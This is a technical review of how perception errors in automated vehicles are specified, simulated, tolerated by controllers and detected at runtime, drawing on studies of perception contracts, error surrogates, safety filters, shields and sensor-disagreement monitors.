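Badithela and colleagues argue that the best detector depends on the planner and the safety requirement. This is right for a finished car, where the same perception error can be harmless with one controller and fatal with another. But it means that a detector's good score on one car does not carry over to another. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) accepts this limit and recommends validating the planner first, then comparing only scores obtained with the same planner.

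The aircraft in the collision-avoidance test flew in straight lines, so the 37 per cent reduction may not hold for aircraft that turn. Zones are less sensitive to the choice of scenarios because they depend on the state, not on how often it occurs in the data.

Topan and colleagues raise a different problem: scores that rank detectors do not show whether even the best one is good enough.

### A pass-or-fail score for each state

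A perception contract specifies the set $M(x)$ of estimates that the perception module may return when the true state is $x$. For each labelled image, a program looks up $x$ and checks whether the module's estimate lies in $M(x)$. A state passes if all the estimates from its test images lie in this set.

In the toy lane-keeping example, when the car is 0.5 metres from the centre, any estimate between −0.2 and 2.2 metres keeps it within the safe limit of 0.6 metres. An estimate of 1.4 metres is therefore safe despite an error of 0.9 metres. An estimate of −0.3 metres has a smaller error, 0.8 metres, but is unsafe because the controller would move the car to 0.65 metres.

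A contract can also cover missed objects. Let $d$ be the distance to a pedestrian in the car's path, $v$ the speed, $a$ the braking deceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. Reporting nothing is acceptable if the car could still stop after one more frame without braking:

$$d - v\,\Delta t \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

For the car with detector B, this means a distance of at least 9.3 metres. The first six misses, from 15 down to 10 metres, satisfy the contract, but the seventh, at 9 metres, violates it. All of detector A's misses satisfy the contract because the parked cars are not in the way. Recall counts all these misses equally, even though only the one at 9 metres leaves the car unable to stop in time.

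Engineers should report the worst states as well as the average, because a single failing state invalidates the safety proof. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one state's violation rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent images without a violation, so testing 100 states separately takes about 300,000.

The results still depend on the controller. At 20 metres per second, the same car would have to detect the pedestrian from 35 metres away, so a controller that drives faster needs a stricter contract.

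## Perception error models in simulation tests of automated vehicles

Whether a perception error causes a crash depends on the controller, so many testers run the controller in a simulator, feed it errors and count the crashes. The simulator keeps an exact list of the objects in the scene, and testers can introduce errors by altering this list before the driving software reads it. This method doesn't require camera images or a neural detector.

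### Why testers leave out the images

The alternative is to render images or laser scans and run the real perception module on them, which is slow. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021), each frame took 1.64 seconds on a laptop processor with a simulated lidar and a neural detector, and 0.09 seconds with a small error model in place of both. The detector alone took 1.51 seconds, so a graphics processor would narrow the gap, at extra cost.

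Testers also doubt that a detector makes the same mistakes on rendered scenes as on real ones. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives both reasons for simulating perception outputs directly. The method needs only a map, bounding boxes and paths, which a test engineer can sketch in minutes.

Rendering is improving. In preliminary tests for *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system never completed its scenario with standard rendered images but completed every run with images from a reconstruction of the real scene. Still, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) found that neither realistic looks nor matching outputs reliably show that a perception model uses the same evidence in a real scene and its synthetic copy. For example,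 a detector might recognise a synthetic car by a flaw in the rendering and then miss the real one.

### Building an error sampler from recorded drives

A surrogate is a cheap stand-in for the perception module. It takes the true scene and returns a perceived scene, drawn at random, in which objects may be shifted, missing, invented or late. Piazzoni and colleagues write this as

$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx \text{S\&P}(W) = W + E,$$

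where $W$ is the list of true objects, $\text{S\&P}$ the sensors and perception software, and $E$ the error. The plus sign is symbolic, since a missed pedestrian is not a number that one can add.

They built their surrogate from the 1,000 labelled scenes of nuScenes, each 20 seconds long:

1. Replay the recorded sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and store the objects it reports.
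2. Match each report to a labelled object at most 10 metres away. A labelled object without a match is a miss.
3. Sort the labelled objects by distance (in steps of 10 metres), direction (in sectors of 30 degrees) and four levels of visibility.
4. For each combination, fit seven numbers. Two give the chances that a detected object stays detected and that a missed one reappears. The other five describe a Gaussian distribution of errors in distance and direction.
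5. In the simulator, look up the combination for each object at each step, draw whether the module detects it and, if so, draw its position error.

The result depends on the matching rule. A report 9 metres from the true car counts here as a detection with a large position error, but with a 5-metre limit it would count as a miss and a false object. The grid also needs a lot of data, because extending it to 100 metres gives 480 combinations and 3,360 parameters to fit. *CoPEM* (2022) keeps the same structure, with a detection model and an error distribution for each condition.

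It matters where the recordings come from. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, trained the lidar detector CenterPoint once on nuScenes and once on scans simulated in CARLA, and counted the vehicles that each version missed:

| Distance | Missed in nuScenes | Missed in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 3.1% | 1.0% |
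| 10–20 m | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 20–30 m | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| 30–40 m | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| 40–50 m | 64.7% | 18.5% |

The simulated lidar had 64 beams and the real one had 32, and the traffic also differed, so the rendering accounts for only part of the gap. Still, a surrogate fitted to these simulated scans would greatly underestimate the real car's perception errors.

### Three sensor setups on the same road

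Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one surrogate to the camera data, one to the lidar data, and one to the camera, lidar and radar data together. They ran Apollo 500 times with each surrogate in each of three simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
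| A pedestrian walks into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slow vehicle drives ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera surrogate detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. The pedestrian was less dangerous when there was also a vehicle ahead, because the automated car then drove more slowly. Neither result could have been predicted from detection rates alone.

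The camera may look worse here than it is, because the surrogate draws a new position error at every step, which makes the pedestrian seem to jump about. Errors that drifted slowly would give the planner steadier position estimates. The surrogate also never produces false detections, so these runs could not show whether the vehicle brakes for obstacles that don't exist.

### Misses that depend on the traffic

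Traffic simulators represent vehicles as boxes on a map and produce no sensor data. Zhu and Feng designed their surrogate, MIDAR, for such simulators. For each target vehicle near an automated car, MIDAR lists the other vehicles in the line of sight. It then casts 720 imaginary rays around the automated car at different heights and counts how many reach the target, so a lorry can remain visible above the roof of a smaller car. A small transformer network uses this count and the vehicles' sizes and positions to predict whether CenterPoint would detect the target.

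Given one vehicle that CenterPoint detected and one that it missed, MIDAR ranks the two correctly 94 per cent of the time on CARLA data and 86 per cent on nuScenes. It needs less than 0.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 21 for CARLA and CenterPoint, and each simulation step takes a little over a third as long.

To see whether such detail matters, Zhu and Feng compared MIDAR with random dropout, which removes vehicles at random using CenterPoint's miss rate for each distance. They simulated a junction in Singapore where 3 per cent of vehicles were automated and reported the traffic they detected to the signal controller. The average delay per vehicle was 58 seconds with perfect detection, 64 with random dropout and 77 with MIDAR. A lorry can hide the same stretch of road for some time, and the controller then gives the hidden queue too little green time. Scattered misses do less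 harm because other vehicles in the queue remain visible. The test shows that the pattern of misses matters, but it did not include a real detector and so cannot confirm the 77-second figure.

MIDAR also leaves out false objects. Zhu and Feng justify this by saying that such objects are rare, but in their nuScenes data CenterPoint produced 2.65 false objects and 3.30 misses per frame.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) include false objects by generating the detector's entire output at once. Their network starts from the true objects plus a fixed number of free slots, which can become false objects. It can reproduce errors that models of single objects miss, such as one car reported several times at different distances, or a group of objects with related errors. The researchers then searched the errors that are plausible under the model for those that make a planner's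 path end in a collision. This raised the collision rate of a learned planner by up to 85 per cent. Because the search selects harmful errors, the figure measures how vulnerable the planner is, not how often it would crash.

### Injecting chosen faults

Testers can also choose the errors themselves instead of fitting them to a detector. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, distorted the object list in six ways while a simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had the right of way. The study compares 9,661 runs with injected errors to 8,695 without.

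| Injected fault | Collision odds relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle disappears | 5.2 |
| A region 40 to 60 degrees wide goes blind | 4.9 |
| All positions rotate by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.2 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| All distances change by the same random percentage | 1.5 (not significant) |

The published statistics imply that about 1.3 per cent of the runs without injection ended in a collision, so a factor of 5.2 means that about 6 per cent of the runs with injection did. Both the factor and the 6 per cent are averages over fault probabilities from 1 to 50 per cent. The odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at fault probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent, but were 8.5 times as high at 50 per cent.

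The ranking is specific to this junction and this simple controller. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that injection reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The faults alone can't explain this reduction, so something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection. In about half of the injection runs, the program decided at random at the start whether the fault would be active for the whole run. Given the fault probabilities, only about 18 per cent of these runs contained a fault, yet their average smallest distance was 1.73 metres below the baseline. To lower the average that much, the faults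 would have had to cut the distance by 9.5 metres in the affected runs, which is more than the 8.62-metre baseline. The collision odds look more plausible, since they return to roughly the baseline when faults are rare, but the same unidentified difference could affect them too.

### Finding rare crashes with fewer runs

If a good detector has to fail many times in a row to cause a crash, ordinary simulation may never produce one. Importance sampling makes errors more frequent, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, each with probability 1 per cent, so its probability is one in a million. If the simulator instead misses half the time, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or eight in a million, and the weighted average over all runs is again one in a million.

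In general, with $p$ as the probability of run $\tau_i$ under the surrogate and $q$ its probability under the altered sampler, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \text{ crashes}]\;\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

It is difficult to find a sampler that causes crashes through errors that are reasonably likely under the surrogate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents an algorithm that trains the sampler in rounds, starting close to the surrogate. After every 100 runs, the algorithm selects the few most dangerous, even if none ended in a crash, and adjusts the sampler to make similar errors more likely.

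In the test, a car followed another at 70 kilometres per hour and had to brake when the car in front stopped abruptly. A gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash. The surrogate imitated the camera detector YOLOv3 on 37,498 labelled road users from the KITTI data.

| Sampling method | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's own error rates | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
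| Misses half the time | 100 | 77 | $2.6\cdot10^{-48}$ |
| Misses half the time | 1,000 | 748 | $4.8\cdot10^{-44}$ |
| Adaptive, after ten rounds of 100 runs | 100 | 52 | $5.0\cdot10^{-15}$ |

The adaptive method needed 1,200 runs, including 100 to set the sampler's starting point. With the surrogate's own error rates, a tester would expect one crash in about 200 trillion runs. The learned sampler leaves the detection rate almost unchanged while the cars are far apart and lowers it only as they reach the distance where failing to brake matters.

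An estimate can be unreliable even when a high share of the simulations end in crashes. Setting the miss rate to one half produced the most crashes, but nearly all of them involved extremely improbable errors, and the estimate was 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one. Its reported standard error was only 18 per cent of the estimate, so the mistake was not apparent from those two figures alone. The adaptive sampler could also have overlooked a more probable way to crash, and nobody can run enough ordinary simulations to check.

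The surrogate is a larger concern because it draws each frame's error independently, given the object's type, position and visibility. It was trained on single images, which contain no information about how long misses last. If real misses persist from frame to frame, long runs of them can be many orders of magnitude more likely than under the surrogate. Adaptive sampling can find the surrogate's rare crashes efficiently, but the figure of $5\cdot10^{-15}$ is little evidence about a real car. Innes and Ramamoorthy state that they assume their surrogate is well calibrated, and they list weather and time of day among the factors it omits.

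### Whether similar errors lead to similar driving

All these methods assume that a car driven by the surrogate's errors behaves like one driven by the real module's errors. If, at every step and given the full history, the probabilities that the surrogate and the real module assign to any set of outputs differ by at most $\eta$, then the crash probabilities over $T$ steps differ by at most $T\eta$. For $\eta = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this bound is 10 percentage points, which is tolerable for comparing poor systems but useless for estimating the probability of rare crashes. The condition is strict, and matching average miss rates is not enough to meet it, because the averages do not account for the history or the surrounding traffic.

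Sadeghi and colleagues tested the assumption in CARLA by comparing a real lidar detector with a neural surrogate and with simpler error models. In one scenario, the vehicle in front changes lane and reveals a parked car.

| Source of the object list | Hardest braking (share of maximum) | Time of hardest braking | Average distance from the car driven with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector | 100% | 13.5 s | 0 m |
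| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Misses with exact positions | 52% | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Position and speed noise without misses | 38% | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
| Perfect perception | 9% | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

Missed detections delayed the braking in this scenario, so a model with noise but no missed detections was hardly better than assuming perfect perception. The models could rank differently in a scenario where the car has to judge a narrow gap.

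They then ran a much larger set of drives from a public CARLA benchmark, with a different detector:

| | Lidar detector | Neural surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of the route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The surrogate matched the detector much more closely than perfect perception did, but the collision counts overstate the agreement. With the surrogate, the median time between collisions was 50 per cent longer than with the detector, and the car completed more of its routes. In some drives the real detector mistook street furniture for obstacles, which disrupted the planner, and the surrogate cannot produce this error. The surrogate was also trained on drives from the same benchmark.

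Zhu and Feng found similar agreement when they reconstructed the paths of all vehicles on a simulated motorway using detections from a few automated cars. The average position error was 1.53 metres with CenterPoint, 1.52 with MIDAR and 1.37 with random dropout. This is good evidence for modelling occlusion, although the test concerned traffic measurement, not crashes.

Both studies used simulated scans even for the real detectors, so they show that a surrogate can replace a detector inside a simulator. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that validating a surrogate of a real sensor setup would require physical driving tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the surrogate's errors with real ones is easier, but they consider it less effective.

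### A simulated failure rate is not a proof

A simulated failure rate describes how often a car crashed in the sampled runs. A proof based on a perception contract covers every starting state in the safe set and every sequence of allowed estimates, however improbable. If one improbable sequence leads to a crash, the proof fails, but the simulated rate hardly changes. However, testers can simulate planners and traffic far too complicated for a proof.

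The zeros for lidar illustrate the difference. After 500 runs without a near-collision, the true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), and that limit applies to the surrogate. More runs would reduce the sampling error but not the error from an overly optimistic surrogate.

A failure rate per scenario must also be converted to a rate per hour, which depends on how often the scenario occurs. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, estimate such frequencies from recordings of human drivers and combine them with the probabilities that perception overlooks a hazard or detects it late. In their model, a car meets at least 170 situations that require braking per hour of fast driving between intersections. They put the accident rate of an average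 German driver at about $10^{-5}$ per hour. To match that rate, the car could crash in at most one in 17 million of these situations.

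## Controllers that act on the set of possible true states

A controller on the road has only an estimate of the true state, so it cannot look up the contract's set for that state. Some controllers instead use an inverse contract to find the true states that could have produced the estimate, then look for a command that is safe in all of them.

### The inverse contract

The inverse of a contract $M$ assigns to each estimate $y$ the set

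$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

If the module conforms to $M$, this set contains the true state. To prove it, let $x$ be the true state and $y = h(x,e)$ the estimate. Conformance means $y \in M(x)$, which is by definition equivalent to $x \in M^{-1}(y)$. If the module conforms only with some probability, the set also contains the true state only with some probability. While the car is in the safe set $R$, the controller can also ignore states in $M^{-1}(y)$ outside $R$.

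A narrow contract can have a wide inverse. Suppose the toy car's module badly understates distances, and its estimate is always within 5 centimetres of a tenth of the true distance:

$$M(x) = [\,0.1x - 0.05,\ 0.1x + 0.05\,], \qquad M^{-1}(y) = [\,10y - 0.5,\ 10y + 0.5\,].$$

Each set of allowed estimates is 10 centimetres wide, but each inverse set is a metre wide because positions far apart give nearly the same estimate. In the extreme case, a module that always outputs zero conforms to a contract that allows only one estimate per state, and the inverse of that estimate is the whole safe set.

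An inverse set can also have gaps. If a module measures the distance to the nearest lane centre to within 5 centimetres, an estimate of zero on a three-lane road means the vehicle could be in any of three strips, each 10 centimetres wide and centred on a different lane. Scarbro and Mangal call it "aliasing" when different states produce the same or very similar observations.

### One command for the whole set

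In the toy example, a crosswind now also moves the car by up to 10 centimetres per step. The car is 0.6 metres from the centre, at the edge of the safe set, and the module reports 0.02 metres. The original controller corrects by half the estimate, or 1 centimetre, and the wind can then carry the car to 0.69 metres.

According to the inverse contract, the car is between −0.3 and 0.7 metres from the centre, or between −0.3 and 0.6 if it is still in the safe set. For possible positions from $a$ to $b$, a correction $c$ is safe in all of them if

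$$b - 0.5 \le c \le a + 0.5.$$

Any correction between 0.1 and 0.2 metres therefore keeps the car safe, even though perception is as poor as before.

Such a correction exists only if $b - a$ is at most 1 metre, which is always true for this module. If the module erred by 6 centimetres instead of 5, an estimate of zero would leave every position from −0.6 to 0.6 possible. No single correction would be safe for all of those positions, even though each has a safe correction.

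Inverse contracts are useful when a module conforms only to a contract that is too loose for the existing controller. If the contract were correct for that controller, the car would be safe without an inverse contract.

### Tightening the safety constraint

Checking every possible state is often too slow while a machine is moving. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues instead check a stricter condition only at the estimated state.

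A control barrier function $H(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Its rate of change is $p(x) + q(x)u$, where $p(x)$ is the change without any command and $q(x)u$ the effect of command $u$. The system stays safe if

$$p(x) + q(x)\,u \ge -\alpha H(x)$$

for some positive constant $\alpha$. The system may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly. A safety filter takes the ordinary controller's command and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this inequality.

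If the filter has only an estimate $y$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, it uses the measurement-robust version:

$$p(y) + q(y)\,u - \varepsilon\,\big(L_p + \alpha L_H + L_q\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha H(y).$$

The constants $L_p$, $L_H$ and $L_q$ bound how fast $p$, $H$ and $q$ change with the state. The subtracted term is large enough to cover any difference between the estimate and the true state, so the original inequality holds at the true state too.

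No command satisfies the robust inequality when

$$\|q(y)\| \le \varepsilon L_q \quad\text{and}\quad p(y) + \alpha H(y) < \varepsilon\,(L_p + \alpha L_H).$$

Under the first condition, a stronger command adds at least as much uncertainty as benefit. Under the second, doing nothing is not enough either.

This can happen even when a safe command exists. Suppose the command is the car's sideways speed, and take $H(x) = 0.36 - x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$. Then $p = 0$, $q = -2x$, $L_q = 2$ and $L_H = 1.2$. With an estimate of 0.1 metres and an error of up to 0.3, both conditions hold ($0.2 \le 0.6$ and $0.35 < 0.36$), so the filter finds no command. Yet the car is at most 0.4 metres from the centre and would be safe if it did not move sideways.

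Engineers often let the filter violate the inequality at a high penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway whose position and tilt they estimated from camera images. With an assumed error limit of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the limit, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

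A fixed limit is especially doubtful for unfamiliar images. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes $\varepsilon$ grow with the network's uncertainty, measured for example by how much several copies of the network disagree. The filter kept a model racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation. The paper offers no proof, and the method fails if the network is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes it more likely that no command satisfies the inequality.

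### A quadcopter that measures again

Engineers can also learn the inverse set directly from data. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a small network to output an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. The training loss penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value or are too large.

They used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad whose position it had to estimate by camera. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. If the ellipsoid fit inside this box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew towards the pad until it reached the ellipsoid's surface, then measured again.

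The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that always relied on its first measurement failed in 9. The comparison shows that a second measurement helps, but any rule that required another measurement closer to the pad might have provided some of the benefit. With only 10 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

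The ellipsoids were tight enough to be useful, but changing one camera setting made them unreliable. The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. When Sun and colleagues lengthened this delay by increasing the camera's buffer from one image to five, without retraining, the share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose from 0.19 to 11.05 per cent. (The first test must have been larger than the roughly 300 measurements they describe, because 0.19 per cent of 300 is less than one.)

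### Shields for calibrated sets

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined conformal prediction with a shield, which removes unsafe actions from a controller's options:

1. For each true state $x$, list the actions $\Delta(x)$ after which the chance of failure within five steps is at most $\lambda$, assuming perfect perception and the best choices from then on.
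2. Calibrate the perception network so that it returns a set $S$ of states, which contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
3. Permit only the actions in $\bigcap_{x \in S} \Delta(x)$, which are acceptable in every state in the set.

If $S$ contains the true state, every permitted action is acceptable in that state. For a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images, $S$ contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

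The guarantee does not extend to a whole run, because the shield changes which states the system visits. Scarbro and colleagues leave this problem to future work. For perfect perception, they prove that if the shield always leaves at least one action, the chance of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest value they tested, and 30 steps, the bound is 96 per cent.

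The shield was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that followed the centre line of a taxiway. Higher coverage led to fewer failures, but the sets of possible states became larger and the robot more often got stuck with no permitted action. The robot completed more runs at 95 per cent coverage than it did with a shield that trusted a single estimate, but fewer at 99 per cent and above.

Scarbro and Mangal later reported results for 20-step runs with the same perception data. At the setting with the fewest failures, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs, got stuck in 85.5 per cent and succeeded in 2 per cent. At the setting with the most successes, it succeeded in 25 per cent of runs and failed in most of the others.

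One reason is that an improbable state in the set can block an action just as a probable one can. The set also comes from a single image, although earlier images and commands could rule out some states. Scarbro and Mangal's own shield uses this history to track the probability of each state, with intervals for the error rates. It permits an action if, even in the worst case, the action is acceptable with probability at least $\beta$. At the setting that gave the fewest failures, it failed in 32 per cent of runs, got stuck in 46 per cent and completed 22 per cent. A simpler version that uses single error rates instead of intervals completed up to 38 per cent.

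All these results are far too poor for a real aircraft. The formal guarantee is also weak. At the highest threshold tested, $\beta = 0.95$, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues keep the existing controller but give it the riskiest state in the inverse set instead of the estimated state. They posted their paper in September 2026, but a draft with the same results was online in 2024.

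The simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, learned the inverse contract from about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states. Repeated queries with the same estimate give slightly different answers, and the range of those answers forms the set of possible true states.

The safety proof assumes that the set contains the true state and that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The second assumption makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough for a 10-metre gap is also hard enough for a 15-metre gap. It can fail for steering. In the crosswind example, the toy car was between −0.3 and 0.6 metres from the centre. The riskiest position is 0.6, where the original controller would correct by 0.3 metres. If the car is at −0.3, this correction and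 the wind could take it to −0.7. Miao and colleagues include distance from the lane centre in their measure of risk, so their theorem may not apply when the car could be on either side.

The tests covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, or 54 scenarios. With exact knowledge of the state, the car was safe in all of them. With camera-based perception, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the scenarios that remained unsafe were unevenly distributed:

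| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 0 |

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 failures and found that the learned set did not always contain the true state, so the theorem did not apply. This is probably only part of the explanation. On test data, the set missed the true state 8.8 per cent of the time, so many of the successful runs probably had misses too. All three controllers also used the same perception module and learned sets. Pure pursuit may have taken the car into states that were rare in the training data, or it may have reacted worse to the same misses.

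In the 33 corrected scenarios, the car took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception. That average leaves out the 12 failures. The published figures for clear weather, where the correction was unnecessary, average 2.6 per cent. The correction therefore slowed the car only slightly, but it did so by about as much when the car didn't need it as when it did.

### When no command is safe in every possible state

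Caution reduces performance more when the possible states require opposite commands. If a robot doesn't know whether it is slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, it should turn left from some of its possible positions and right from others. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters that require one command to be safe in every possible state become too cautious in such cases. Filters that add an error margin at the estimate tend to allow collisions when errors are large.

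One proposed compromise assumes the worst possible state when predicting what happens without a command, but uses the estimate to predict the command's effect. The robot can then commit to one side of an obstacle. This alone does not guarantee safety, because the command may have a different effect in the true state. A further calculation can sometimes confirm that the chosen command is safe. A faster, learned version has no guarantee, but it steered a real four-legged robot through a field of obstacles despite position errors that caused the robot to collide when it used an ordinary filter.

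If no command is safe in every possible state, the machine needs more information or a safe way to wait. The quadcopter could hover and measure again, and a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. A car at motorway speed can do neither, and braking hard may be dangerous in some of its possible states. Engineers would therefore have to check in advance that every estimate the module could return leaves at least one safe command. Routes with small perception errors, like those Leeman and colleagues plan, make this easier.

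The inverse set may also contain no safe states. If the toy car's module reports 0.2 metres, the car must be between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the centre, well outside the safe set. Either the car has left the safe set or the module has violated its contract. In both cases, the safety proof no longer applies and the car needs a fallback controller that does not rely on this estimate. However, most violations are harder to notice because the set still contains plausible states, but not the true one.

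## Detecting contract violations and switching to fallback control

A car on the road can't check its estimates against the contract, because it doesn't know the true state. If it could measure that state reliably by other means, it would steer by that measurement instead. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of a violation, and none of these signs appears in every violation.

### Disagreement between sensors

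If the radar reports an obstacle where the camera reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor for the driving system Apollo that uses 18 tests to compare camera, lidar, radar and the fused result in pairs. A test fails if the two sources report different numbers of obstacles in the area both can see, place the same obstacle more than 2.5 metres apart, or classify it differently. A diagnostic graph links each test to the faults that could make it fail, and an algorithm infers the most likely faults from the test results.

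In simulated traffic, most versions of the monitor detected over 80 per cent of faults, and over 90 per cent of their alarms were genuine. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was enough to detect faults. The more elaborate inference mainly helped identify which component was at fault.

In one scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected the deer, so the alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then lapsed for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and the lidar and camera both missed it.

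The main weakness of comparing sensors is that several faulty components can give wrong results that agree with one another (*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, 2020). On real roads, camera and lidar often miss the same objects. Comparison can also miss small errors, since a tolerance of 2.5 metres is far too coarse for a car with less than a metre to spare in its lane.

### Estimates that the dynamics cannot explain

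A car can't move three metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so an estimate that jumps this far must be wrong. More generally, a monitor can test whether any state and disturbance within the model's limits is consistent with the last few estimates and commands.

Such a test can't detect a constant bias. Suppose the toy car's module always adds $b$ to the distance, so that $y(t) = x(t) + b$. The controller moves the car by half the estimate, and the next estimate is

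$$y(t+1) = x(t) - \tfrac12 y(t) + b = \tfrac12\, y(t).$$

If a perception module adds a constant error of $b$ metres to the true distance, its estimates converge to zero while the car settles $b$ metres from the lane centre. A perfect module would give the same sequence of estimates if the car had started $b$ metres further over. A module that reports a tenth of the true distance is easier to detect, because its estimates shrink by only 5 per cent per step when the dynamics predict 50 per cent.

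*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) combines a consistency test of this kind with a second monitor. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption of the safety proof holds. In the simplest version, the confidence in the whole proof is the product of the two probabilities. Multiplying them is valid if the assumptions are independent given the observations.

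They tested the method on a mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table gives the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a moment from a safe run than to one from an unsafe run, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State and noise within the verified range | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Recent observations consistent with the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
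| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product is useful as a warning, but its probabilities are too unreliable to be the only basis for judging whether a vehicle is safe. For the mountain car, the stated confidence exceeded the actual share of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in the worst range. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious hardly helped, because it made the consistency test even more overconfident at confidence levels above 90 per cent. Neither of the two systems tested used a camera.

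### Unfamiliar conditions and images

A contract covers only a range of environments $E'$, so a monitor can also check whether the vehicle is still inside that range. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in landing images. One checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation, taken from other instruments, lie within the planned approach. Another measures brightness, saturation, edges and overall variety in the image and rejects values that were rare in training. The third looks for unusual values in the network's last layer.

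The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test images. The published rates imply the following results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 11% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 41% | 17.7% |

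A monitor that rejected 10 per cent of images at random would catch about 10 per cent of the errors. On this test set, the first two monitors did hardly better than random rejection. Combining monitors that reject at random would also give nearly additive gains, though Dario and colleagues take such gains as a sign that their monitors complement each other. Together, the monitors reject 31 per cent of all images needlessly, and perception is only slightly more reliable on the images they accept than on the full test set.

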